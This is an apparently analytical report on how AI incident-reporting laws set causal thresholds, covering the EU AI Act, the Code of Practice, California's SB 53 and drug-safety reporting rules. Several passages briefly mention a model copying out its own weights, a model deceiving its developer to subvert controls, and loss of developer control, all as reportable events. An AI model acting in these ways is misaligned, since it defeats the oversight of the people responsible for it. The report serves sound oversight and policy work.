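# Causal attribution thresholds for reporting harms from AI systems

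## What a reporting trigger is and where causation enters it

In incident reporting, companies, professionals or members of the public send an account of a harmful event to a body that oversees the product. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have relied on it for decades, and a few governments now require it for AI. Every such scheme needs a reporting trigger, the set of conditions that oblige or invite someone to file a report. One of those conditions usually concerns cause. A law can call for a report of any harm that happened while an AI system was in use, or only of harm that the system probably caused. The causal threshold is how strong the evidence linking the product to the harm must be before a report is due. Where lawmakers set it strongly affects which failures anyone can later count or study.

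Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to help read chest scans, and the tool marks a scan as clear although it shows a small tumour. The doctor relies on that result, and the patient goes untreated for a year while the cancer spreads. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes a case much like this among its examples of harm that an AI system causes indirectly. Such cases raise the questions of who has to report the harm and on what evidence.

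Three organisations may have contributed to that one wrong result. A model developer trained the general-purpose model. An integrator, which EU law calls a downstream provider, built the radiology product on top of it. The hospital, which used the product, is the deployer. One company can fill two of these roles. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observe that most model developers also run the service their users see, but they think intermediaries that combine several developers' models could become common.

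Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the provider of the finished system, here the integrator, must report. The hospital must inform the provider, within 24 hours on the Commission's interpretation, and then the authorities. However, diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device, and for medical devices the Act's reporting duty covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so the injury itself falls under device law.

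The evidence is just as scattered. The hospital has the patient's file and the doctor's account of what happened. The integrator has the product's logs and settings, and the model developer knows most about how the model behaves in general. None of them can easily settle the causal question alone.

### The parts of a trigger

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designer of a reporting system has to specify: which events to report, what information to send, who reports, on what timeline, who sees the reports, and what penalties and protections apply. Five parts matter for the trigger itself.

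- The type of event. It may be an injury, a malfunction, a breach of someone's rights, or a near miss, which is an event that could have caused harm and did not.
- Severity. Mandatory schemes mostly cover deaths and serious injuries.
- The causal threshold.
- Who must know. A radiologist's private doubt is not yet the integrator's knowledge, and a duty that rests on the integrator may not bite until word reaches it.
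- When the clock starts. It can run from the harm itself, from the moment someone learns of the harm, or from the moment someone connects the harm with the product. US road-safety regulators want data on crashes of automated vehicles within a day of the crash, according to Gailmard and colleagues.

Causation tends to enter the other four parts too. The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, so the type of event already includes a causal link. The clock also depends on causation. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the report is due as soon as the provider has established a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, and at the latest 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident. On a literal reading, a hospital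 that knows a patient is very ill but has not yet considered the AI system as a possible cause is not aware of a serious incident.

Near misses raise a different difficulty. There is no harm to trace back to a cause, so the reporter has to judge what the product could have done. Such events are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A trigger that requires actual harm would have missed most of those incidents.

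### From the ward to the database

Someone first has to notice the missed tumour. Late cancer diagnoses are common and don't in themselves suggest that software was involved. Someone then has to suspect the tool, which probably means going back to the old scan and seeing the tumour alongside the tool's all-clear result. Wei and Heim point out that detecting an incident is distinct from attributing it to AI, or to a particular AI system. A hospital can correctly log the event as a doctor's error without recording that software contributed to it.

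A person who suspects harm must then tell someone, and people tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem went to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If complaints about AI follow the same pattern, model developers will hear directly about only a small part of the harm their models contribute to.

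Someone at the company then compares the facts with the causal threshold and decides whether a report is due. That person often has the best access to the logs but works for the organisation with the most to lose. If they decide a report is due, the company still has to file it, and the agency has to record it in a way that lets people find it later. A report that doesn't mention the AI tool is of little use to anyone searching for AI failures.

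The causal threshold formally applies only at the judging stage, but it probably affects earlier stages too, because a doctor who knows that only likely cases count has less reason to pass on a suspicion. Underreporting can therefore mean either the share of events that meet the trigger but that nobody reports, or the share of harms caused by the product that never reach the record. A stricter threshold can improve a company's compliance, because the company has fewer events to report, while leaving more of the harm unrecorded.

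### How strong the link must be

The thresholds in use, or under discussion, run from mere presence to proof. The missed tumour would meet them at different moments.

| Causal threshold | When the missed tumour becomes reportable |
|---|---|
| Involvement | The hospital used the tool on this scan, whatever the reason for the late diagnosis |
| Reasonable possibility | The tool called the scan clear, and that could have delayed treatment |
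| Reasonable likelihood | The doctor's notes suggest that the tool's result settled the matter |
| More likely than not | Reviewers conclude that a correct result would probably have led to treatment in time |
| Established cause | An investigation confirms the error, the doctor's reliance on it and the harm that followed |

A trigger at the involvement level is an involvement rule, and one at reasonable possibility is a suspicion rule. Triggers at the three stricter levels are causal-link rules, which require someone to establish the link or judge it likely. Only "more likely than not" corresponds to a number, a probability above one half. The AI Act's phrase, "reasonable likelihood", has no agreed figure, and the Commission puts both "reasonably likely" and "more probable" in the same bracket in its draft, without choosing between them.

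Every level above involvement depends on what it means to cause something. Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which something causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. The European Commission adopts this test in its draft and applies it to the harm "in its concrete form". On a natural reading, a death meets the test even if the person would have died anyway, but years later.

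The test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the result can depend on which alternative is chosen. Under the Commission's wording, the comparison is with a case where the incident or malfunction did not occur, so the tool read the scan correctly. Another possible comparison is with the doctor working without the tool. If the tumour was so faint that this doctor would have missed it unaided, the malfunction is a but-for cause of the harm, but the hospital's decision to use the tool is not.

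The but-for test can also identify several causes of the same harm. The model's blind spot, the integrator's sensitivity setting and the hospital's staffing may all pass. But if a second radiologist had independently called the scan clear, and either reading was enough to send the patient home, neither reading passes. The Commission also excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors. A provider could invoke that exclusion by arguing that the doctor should have looked harder.

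Whether a tool can cause a type of harm is a separate question from whether it caused the harm in a particular case, and answering one does not answer the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have tumours, and that doctors miss 20 of them when working alone and 30 when working with the tool. The tool clearly causes missed tumours in general. But if it found no tumours that doctors alone would have missed, and the files hold nothing to tell the cases apart, the chance that any one of the 30 missed tumours would have been found without the tool is one in three. An honest reporter who makes this comparison under a "more likely than not" rule would report none of the 30 cases, although introducing the tool harmed ten of those patients.

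Conversely, a saved output and a doctor's note can make a single case fairly clear before anyone knows what a new product is capable of. The European Commission says on its general page about the *AI Act* that it is often not possible to find out why an AI system made a decision. For the missed tumour, this is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the but-for test depends on what the tool reported and what the doctor did with it. The tool's reasons matter more for working out whether it will do the same to other patients. That also depends partly on collecting single cases, and a strict causal threshold keeps them from being reported.

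### A report and a judgment

A court that holds a company liable assigns blame and makes the company pay, and its decision is hard to undo. In ordinary civil cases, English and American courts generally require the claimant to show that the claim is more likely true than not. A report only tells an authority that something may need examining, and the reporter can correct it later. A mistaken report wastes some hours of work on both sides, so it makes sense to accept far more mistakes in reports than in judgments.

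The EU's reporting procedures follow this logic. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal's account of the Commission's template for the most capable general-purpose models, describes how the provider first sends what it knows and notes what is missing. The provider can leave the root cause analysis for the final report, due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. For high-risk systems, the provider must also notify the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If providers had to prove cause before reporting, they would finish their own inquiries before any authority knew about the incident.

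Others worry that reports will be used outside the authority, since claimants' lawyers ask for them and journalists count them. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the firm adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Wei and Heim note in the shorter version of their paper, published in 2026, that individuals and companies commonly give fear of liability as a top reason for their reporting decisions. They cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians were more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from use in court. They also cite work suggesting that firms that expect litigation deliberately keep less documentation, which would weaken the evidence of cause as well as reduce the number of reports.

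This is a serious objection to careless publication but a weaker argument for a high causal threshold. A company that files under a causal-link rule more or less tells the regulator that its product probably caused the harm, which would help a claimant. Under an involvement rule, the company concedes only that its product was involved. The low threshold also creates a publicity problem, since a newspaper can present a count of reports as a count of injuries. But lawmakers can deal with legal exposure separately from the threshold. In a comparison of US systems, Gailmard and colleagues find that the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots and other aviation staff, shields reporters from civil liability and gives them immunity from enforcement by the aviation regulator. California's scheme for data breaches gives reporters no protection.

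### Which threshold for which purpose

Wei and Heim studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States and divided the design of reporting systems into seven choices: the policy goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The causal threshold is not one of the seven. They discuss thresholds as part of the choice about mandatory reporting, and leave open which approach suits AI. However, the first three choices largely determine the causal threshold.

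The goal of reporting matters most in setting the causal threshold. Wei and Heim distinguish learning, which aims to prevent future harm, from accountability, which aims to hold someone responsible for past harm. For learning, a suspicion is worth reporting even if it turns out to be wrong, because many weak reports together may reveal a pattern. The aviation reporting system has taken in more than two million reports since 1975 on roughly this basis. Its success has been hard to copy, though, and only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a version for rail.

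A company that may face penalties needs to know in advance what it must report, and vague wording makes it easier not to report. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach reporting. Companies then left thefts unreported even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A phrase like "reasonable likelihood" could create a similar loophole. An involvement rule leaves very little room for one, because there is usually a record of whether the tool was running.

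How much evidence of causation a rule can fairly require depends on who reports. A patient or nurse can say little more than that the tool was in use and something went wrong. The integrator can be held to a higher standard of analysis, but it also controls what the analysis concludes. The type of incident matters too, because some harms show up only in the aggregate. One rejected job applicant can rarely tell whether a screening tool discriminated, but the results for a thousand applicants might make it obvious.

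The Commission's draft names an early warning system as the first aim of Article 73 and accountability as the second. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare in practice, because the two goals tend to call for opposite design choices, and they suggest that separate systems may work better. Gailmard and colleagues propose something similar, with mandatory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of the rest. They would start narrow because reports that are too thin to assess, or that describe harms the product did not cause, can overwhelm an agency, a concern Wei and Heim share. But a trigger limited to severe harms can still require little evidence of causation. For example, a regulator could require reports only of deaths and permanent injuries, but of every one in which the tool was in use.

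## What AI incident laws require a reporter to know about cause

The EU AI Act is the most complete attempt so far to define when AI incidents must be reported, and it addresses cause in two places. Article 3(49) includes a causal link in its definition of a serious incident, and Article 73 sets out how sure a provider must be of that link before it has to report. The two provisions are hard to reconcile. Depending on how regulators interpret them, a provider either has 15 days to find out what happened or can wait to report until it believes its product was responsible.

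### The definition and the duty

Article 3(49) covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights.

The Act does not define "incident". In its draft guidance of September 2025, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. A reporter therefore needs to know that the system went wrong and that this led to the harm. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, which the Commission quotes in a footnote, is wider because it includes harm that results from the mere use of an AI system.

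The difference matters for a product that errs at its advertised rate. Suppose the radiology tool's documented miss rate is 5%. A single missed tumour is consistent with that rate, which suggests that nothing malfunctioned. But it is also a misclassification, which is on the Commission's list. The list is probably the better guide, since otherwise a provider could avoid reporting errors by stating the error rate in its documentation.

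Article 73 sets two standards of belief and three deadlines. The current wording appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under the general rule in paragraph 2, a report is due once the reporter has established a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood", and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the serious incident. If someone has died, paragraph 4 makes the report due as soon as the provider or deployer "suspects" a causal relationship, with an outer limit of ten days. For disruption of critical infrastructure and for "widespread infringements", which harm people in several member states, paragraph 3 allows two days from awareness and has no causal wording of its own.

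Under the Act, the duty to report most harms depends on a causal link, but for deaths a suspicion of one is enough. Asking for less evidence when the harm is worse is sensible, but the Commission's draft guidance omits the word "suspects" when it restates the ten-day deadline for deaths. A compliance officer who used only the guidance could easily miss that a suspicion is enough.

### Whether the 15-day limit is circular

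The 15 days run from when the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident", and an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that doesn't yet accept that link can therefore argue that the period hasn't started, even though the words "in any event" suggest that the deadline also covers providers who are still investigating. On that argument, the period starts only when the provider believes the link exists. It must already report immediately by then, so the deadline would only limit how long an "immediate" report can take.

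In an invented case outside medicine, AI software acts as a safety component in a lift, and on 1 March the doors close on a passenger and break her arm. The manufacturer learns of the injury on 3 March, and on 23 March its engineers conclude that the software probably misjudged the doorway. If awareness means knowing about the injury and that the software was running, the report is due by 18 March, before the engineers have finished. If awareness includes the causal link, no report is due before 23 March, and none would ever be due if the engineers never investigated.

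The wording of Article 73 favours the earlier date. Paragraph 2 refers to a causal link between the AI system and the serious incident. Under the definition in Article 3(49), that would be a link between an AI system and its own malfunction, which hardly needs establishing. The drafters therefore seem to have used "serious incident" in Article 73 to mean the harmful event itself, whose cause may still be unknown. Paragraph 5 also lets providers file an incomplete report first, which would make little sense if they had to settle whether the AI system caused the harm before reporting.

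The Commission's draft gives mixed guidance on how much a provider must know about cause before reporting. It describes a serious incident as one where the malfunction is causal, "or likely to be causal", for the harm. Putting likelihood in the definition lowers what a provider must know before it counts as aware, but a bare suspicion would still not start the 15-day period. For critical infrastructure, though, the Commission tells providers to file an initial report if they don't know after two days whether the disruption is irreversible. Irreversibility is also part of the definition. If a provider can be aware of a serious incident without knowing whether the disruption is irreversible, it's hard to see why cause should be different, but the Commission doesn't extend this approach to cause.

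The provision has a workable reading, so it is not strictly circular. But the reading that delays reports also fits the definition, and providers' lawyers will find it. The final guidance could settle the matter with a sentence stating that the period starts once the provider knows of the harm and of its product's involvement.

### What the Commission counts as a cause

The Commission adds in brackets that the draft's but-for test is met if the harm would "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not have occurred without the malfunction. "Respectively" may be a literal translation of the German *beziehungsweise*, which can mean "or" or "or rather". If it means "or", a provider might have to report even when it puts the chance below 50%, at 40% for example. If it means "or rather", the second phrase corrects the first, and the chance must be above 50%. Neither reading fits the Act's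 rule for deaths, under which suspicion is enough, and guidance can't override the Act.

The Commission illustrates indirect cause with four cases:

- A system analyses a medical image wrongly, and a doctor makes a harmful decision as a result.
- A system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and a doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.
- A credit scoring system wrongly marks someone as unreliable, and the lender refuses a loan.
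- A recruitment system discards highly qualified applicants because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

In each case a person or organisation acts between the system's output and the harm. The Commission takes a broad view of causation and does not treat this as breaking the causal chain. However, the cases are poor guides to what anyone would have to report, because only the recruitment system would clearly lead to a report under Article 73. The medical cases would usually involve medical devices, and the Act leaves injuries from those to device law. The loan refusal is hard to place among the listed harms unless it infringes a fundamental right. The Commission requires large-scale harm for such an infringement, and the refusal is a mistake about one person.

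The Commission then counts causation only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and where the incident "is not due to" unexpected misuse or unexpected user errors. The but-for test allows one harm to have several causes, but a provider could read "due to" as referring to only one of them. In the Commission's medical imaging example, the doctor also made a mistake by relying on a wrong result. If that counted as an unexpected error, the example would be excluded, so the exclusion must be narrower than it looks. It presumably covers errors such as a radiologist uploading the wrong patient's scan. EU device law, by comparison, expressly counts user errors caused by a product's ergonomics as incidents.

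The word "unexpected" also creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a provider can more easily claim that a mistake was unexpected if it never considered the mistake than if it listed it as likely in its own risk assessment.

### Fundamental rights as a filter

Of the four categories of harm in Article 3(49), only the one for fundamental rights sets no threshold of severity. Read literally, it would make every infringement reportable, even a single biased decision. The Commission rejects that reading in its draft because authorities would receive reports that require no action. Under the draft, infringements would be reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights under the EU Charter "on a large scale". The Commission's examples are a recruitment system that excludes people by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods,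 and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

This changes what the reporter has to know about cause. The provider reconstructs one chain of events for an injury, but has to find a pattern across many decisions for a rights infringement. An employer with only a few vacancies probably can't detect such a pattern, and the provider, which sees results from many employers, may hold no data on applicants' ethnicity. The filter also excludes grave infringements that affect only one person. A single wrongful arrest resulting from a false biometric match would apparently not be reportable, however clear the cause.

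The filter matters more than its place in the draft suggests, because in several sectors Article 73 requires reports only of rights infringements. This applies to medical devices and, on the Commission's reading, to AI in critical infrastructure and much of finance, where other EU laws already require incident reports. One of the Commission's examples of such an infringement is a system that uses a proxy for household income to decide where to cut electricity and systematically cuts off poorer areas. If the same system blacked out a whole city by mistake, the operator would report under infrastructure law instead. The AI Act's two-day deadline for infrastructure would therefore rarely apply.

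Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, doubt that developers can apply the rights category at all, because someone would first have to map every relevant obligation, work out what infringes each one, and translate the result into signals that developers can observe in their own data. They also say developers have no measurable threshold for "serious harm to a person's health". That seems too strong, since the Commission's draft lists fairly concrete signs such as hospitalisation, lasting impairment and unplanned surgery. For rights, the draft gives examples and uses the phrase "large scale", but doesn't attach a number to it.

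### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 but had not finalized it by the end of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The EU has postponed much of the law that Article 73 depends on. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026, delays the rules for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are part of products under existing EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

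Article 73 falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 rather than either of these dates, because the Omnibus delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 73 is in another chapter. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the August date, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* records the reporting obligations as in force from then. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also delays the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The most natural conclusion is that the duty exists but nobody is yet subject to it. A regulator could try to apply the classification early for this one purpose, though a fine on that basis looks hard to defend.

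Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates, because Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to report an incident. This alone is likely to keep the number of reports low in the first years.

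The Omnibus does not change the causal wording, but it does change who receives some reports. Where the same company or group built both the general-purpose model and the system, the provider will in most cases report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, under the same deadlines.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duty began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The article has no causal wording, and the European Commission points out in its draft that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models.

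The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary code that model developers can sign to show compliance. Measure 9.3 gives signatories two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment and for rights infringements. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of "the involvement of their model in the incident". A report is due if the model's involvement led to the harm, or if the developer establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did.

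This avoids the problem in Article 73. Suppose attackers permanently wreck a water plant's controls, and on 1 June a developer learns that they used its model to write some of their code. The developer then knows the model was involved, but working out whether the attackers would have succeeded without it may take months. Under the Code, the developer has until 3 June to decide whether it reasonably suspects that the model played a causal role, and it can't delay that date by leaving the question open. If it decides that the model made no difference, it doesn't have to report. The Code doesn't cover cases where the developer first suspects a causal role after the deadline, say on 20 June, but presumably the developer should then report at once.

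"Suspect with reasonable likelihood" is an awkward phrase, since people can suspect things they consider unlikely. It seems to set a threshold between suspicion, which is enough for deaths under Article 73(4) of the Act, and the Act's general causal-link rule. For deaths, the Code therefore requires slightly more evidence than the Act.

The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's list of harms, including cases where someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the model copies them out itself. The theft is reportable even if nobody comes to harm. The initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the material that shows the model's involvement, and the developer must then update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. If several similar incidents occur within a reporting period, the developer may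 include them all in the report on the first one, so a count of reports can understate the number of incidents.

Developers are to include patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses, when they can reasonably connect these to a serious incident that occurred. Measure 9.3 does not require them to report a near miss by itself. A developer that stopped a catastrophe at the last moment could therefore satisfy the incident rules without telling anyone, unless the episode undermined its published safety case enough to require an update.

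The European Commission has already questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that one OpenAI incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

### Triggers that wait for harm

California's SB 53, which the governor approved in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents". Gomez and colleagues compare its triggers with those of the AI Act and conclude that both laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it results in death, bodily injury or property damage. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The paper gives the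 example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but meets neither threshold. Only one of the triggers, a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls, applies without confirmed harm.

A developer that knows its model weights have been stolen usually can't see what the thief does with them, and the people later harmed can't see the theft. Under a trigger like California's, the developer must learn of an injury and connect it to the stolen model before it has to report. Gomez and colleagues call this problem "detection asymmetry". They propose a short list of events that developers must always report, modeled on the World Health Organization's rules, under which a single case of smallpox is notifiable. The list includes theft of weights, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of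 developer control. The Code's five-day rule for stolen weights already covers part of this list in the EU.

The paper proposes eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten incidents. An incident must first pass a test of whether AI was a causal factor, and with what confidence. Five incidents were escalated, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, two of them over causation. In one, Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to make the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In the other, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues treated the AI in that case as a possible means of detection outside the causal chain, though a rule based on AI involvement might well have captured it.

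The causal gate created a different problem for harms that build up gradually. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. OpenAI has disclosed that roughly 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues found that, for any single conversation, nobody can say whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. Both cases met the criteria only because another step let the assessor group incidents with a common root cause and judge them together. EU financial law already requires banks to do this with computer failures. For harms that never stop, the paper suggests reporting a change in their rate above an agreed baseline, much as banks monitor fraud losses.

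In this desk exercise, the researchers applied their own criteria to incidents they had chosen, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The exercise also concerns international escalation, which calls for a higher threshold than a first report to a regulator. These limits don't affect the point about the but-for test, which follows from the test's structure. However, their claim that AI laws assess incidents only one by one needs qualifying for the EU. If the final guidance keeps the "large scale" condition, rights infringements will be reportable only in the aggregate, while injuries will still be reportable only one at a time.

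### Twenty other jurisdictions

Few other governments have chosen a causal threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and the EU, excluding the United States and China. It lists 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are operative provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting and 78 are confirmed absences. Because the records count provisions rather than jurisdictions, the share of absences overstates how many jurisdictions lack a duty. Eight have none, including Canada, Switzerland and South Africa, and France and Germany rely entirely on EU law.

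The researchers checked each duty for four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions include both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in the AI Act, and the third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harm from generative AI. Nineteen provisions include no consequence. The four elements don't cover the strength of causal evidence, so the mapping can't show how many countries use a suspicion rule. Many of the provisions, however, are too vague to contain any causal threshold.

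Countries with no reporting channel for AI often use one from another field, along with its trigger for reporting. Some AI incidents are reported through the cyber incident system in India, and under money-laundering and privacy rules in Israel. An AI failure that involves no data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may therefore fall under no reporting requirement, however clear its cause. Israel's money-laundering authority has adapted its trigger, and asks firms to report when suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes. South Korea's guidelines for financial companies set the lowest threshold, since concern that a serious AI incident *may* occur is enough. But the guidelines are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

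Schwab and colleagues count three of the nine provisions addressed to AI providers as binding and in force, and all three are in the AI Act. Two of them depend on the delayed rules for high-risk systems, so Article 55 is the only provision in the sample that currently obliges any AI provider to report a serious incident. It is also the only one of the three without a fixed deadline.

The main wordings compare as follows.

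| Rule | Wording on cause | What the reporter must believe |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73(2): most serious incidents | A causal link "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link" | The system probably or quite possibly led to the harm; no agreed figure |
| AI Act, Article 73(3): infrastructure, widespread infringements | None beyond "directly or indirectly leads to" in the definition | Unclear; the deadline is two days from awareness |
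| AI Act, Article 73(4): deaths | "as soon as it suspects, a causal relationship" | The system may have led to the death |
| Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 | Without the malfunction, harm "reasonably likely respectively more probable" not to have occurred | Either a reasonable likelihood or more than an even chance |
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(c): models with systemic risk | None | Not stated |
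| Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" | A reasonable suspicion; the clock starts earlier, at known involvement |
| California, SB 53: stolen model weights | The theft results in death, injury or property damage | The harm has happened and the theft led to it |
| California, SB 53: deception of the developer | None | The model deceived its developer to subvert controls; no harm needed |
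| South Korea, financial-sector guidelines (voluntary) | An AI incident has occurred or may occur | A concern that an incident could happen |

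## How drug and medical device rules set the causal threshold

Drug regulators have spent decades deciding how much a reporter must know about cause, and they start by separating adverse events from adverse reactions. An adverse event is any harm to a patient who has taken a drug, whatever caused it. It becomes a suspected adverse reaction when there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. If a woman starts a new blood pressure pill and breaks her leg skiing the next day, that is an adverse event. If she says she felt dizzy just before she fell, it is probably also a suspected adverse reaction. A duty to report adverse events is therefore an involvement rule, which becomes a suspicion rule if it covers only suspected reactions.

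### What counts as a suspicion

The standard wording comes from ICH, where regulators and drug companies from the EU, Japan, the United States and elsewhere agree on common technical rules. Its guideline E2A covers drugs in clinical trials, and E2D covers drugs already on the market. The US text of E2A, FDA's *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guideline on Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), defines a reaction as a response to a drug where a causal relationship is "at least a reasonable possibility, i.e., the relationship cannot be ruled out".

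The two halves of that definition set different thresholds. Doctors can almost never rule out that a drug contributed to a heart attack in a 70-year-old, so the second half would cover nearly every serious event in a trial of older patients. E2A later explains a "reasonable causal relationship" as one that facts or arguments suggest, which requires some positive reason to attribute the event to the drug.

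The current revision of E2D, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), keeps the phrase "reasonable possibility" but drops any reference to ruling out a causal link. According to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), the revision took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026, and companies had until 18 September to adapt. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also adopted the revision, as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*, which replaces a version from 2003.

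Under E2D, an unprompted report from a doctor or patient to the company or a regulator is a spontaneous report, which implies a suspicion that the drug caused the event. The event then meets the definition of a reaction even if the causal relationship is "unknown or unstated". EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), part of the EU's rules for monitoring drug safety, explains that people convey a suspicion by reporting an event. This presumption holds unless they state that they think the event is unrelated or that a causal link can be excluded, even if the company itself has doubts.

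A company that actively collects information, such as by running a patient support programme or systematically reading social media, must assess causality before reporting, because it will find many illnesses that nobody has linked to its drug. E2D calls reports from these sources solicited. The company submits them only if it or the original reporter considers a causal link at least reasonably possible, so it can't overrule a doctor who suspects the drug. The threshold for an online post can therefore depend on how the company found it. If the company finds the post during planned monitoring, someone must assess causality, but if an employee comes across it while looking for something else, the company handles it as a spontaneous report.

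By the same logic, signs of harm that an AI company found by searching its own logs would be solicited reports, while a complaint from a hospital would be a spontaneous report. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between the two.

E2D also largely avoids the uncertainty over when the AI Act's 15 days begin. A valid report needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an event. For cases that need a fast report, the company has 15 calendar days from when anyone working for it, including contractors, has enough information to see that all four are present. If the report is spontaneous, none of the four requires a finding about cause, so the company cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. New medical information starts another 15-day period for a follow-up report.

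Drug regulators limit the number of urgent reports mainly through criteria other than causation. Under E2D, fast reporting applies to events that are both serious and unexpected. An event is unexpected if the product's labelling doesn't already describe it with the same nature and severity. Rules for other events vary by region.

### One regulator, two thresholds

FDA applies different thresholds to the same drug before and after approval. For marketed drugs, section 314.80 of the US federal drug regulations, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". This includes "any failure of expected pharmacological action", so a drug's failure to work can be reportable. The company must report events that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days of first receiving the information.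 It reports most other events quarterly for three years after approval and then once a year.

For clinical trials, section 312.32 is stricter. Under eCFR's *IND safety reporting* (an IND is an application to test an investigational new drug), the trial's sponsor reports an event as a suspected reaction "only if there is evidence to suggest a causal relationship". The rule still uses the phrase "reasonable possibility", but defines it by this test. It is a suspicion rule that requires evidence, and someone's inability to exclude the drug isn't enough. The regulation gives three examples of such evidence:

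- A single case of an uncommon event known to be strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.
- One or more cases of an event that drugs don't commonly cause but that is also rare among the patients in question, such as a torn tendon.
- For events that are common in those patients anyway, an analysis showing that they occur more often in the group taking the drug than in a control group.

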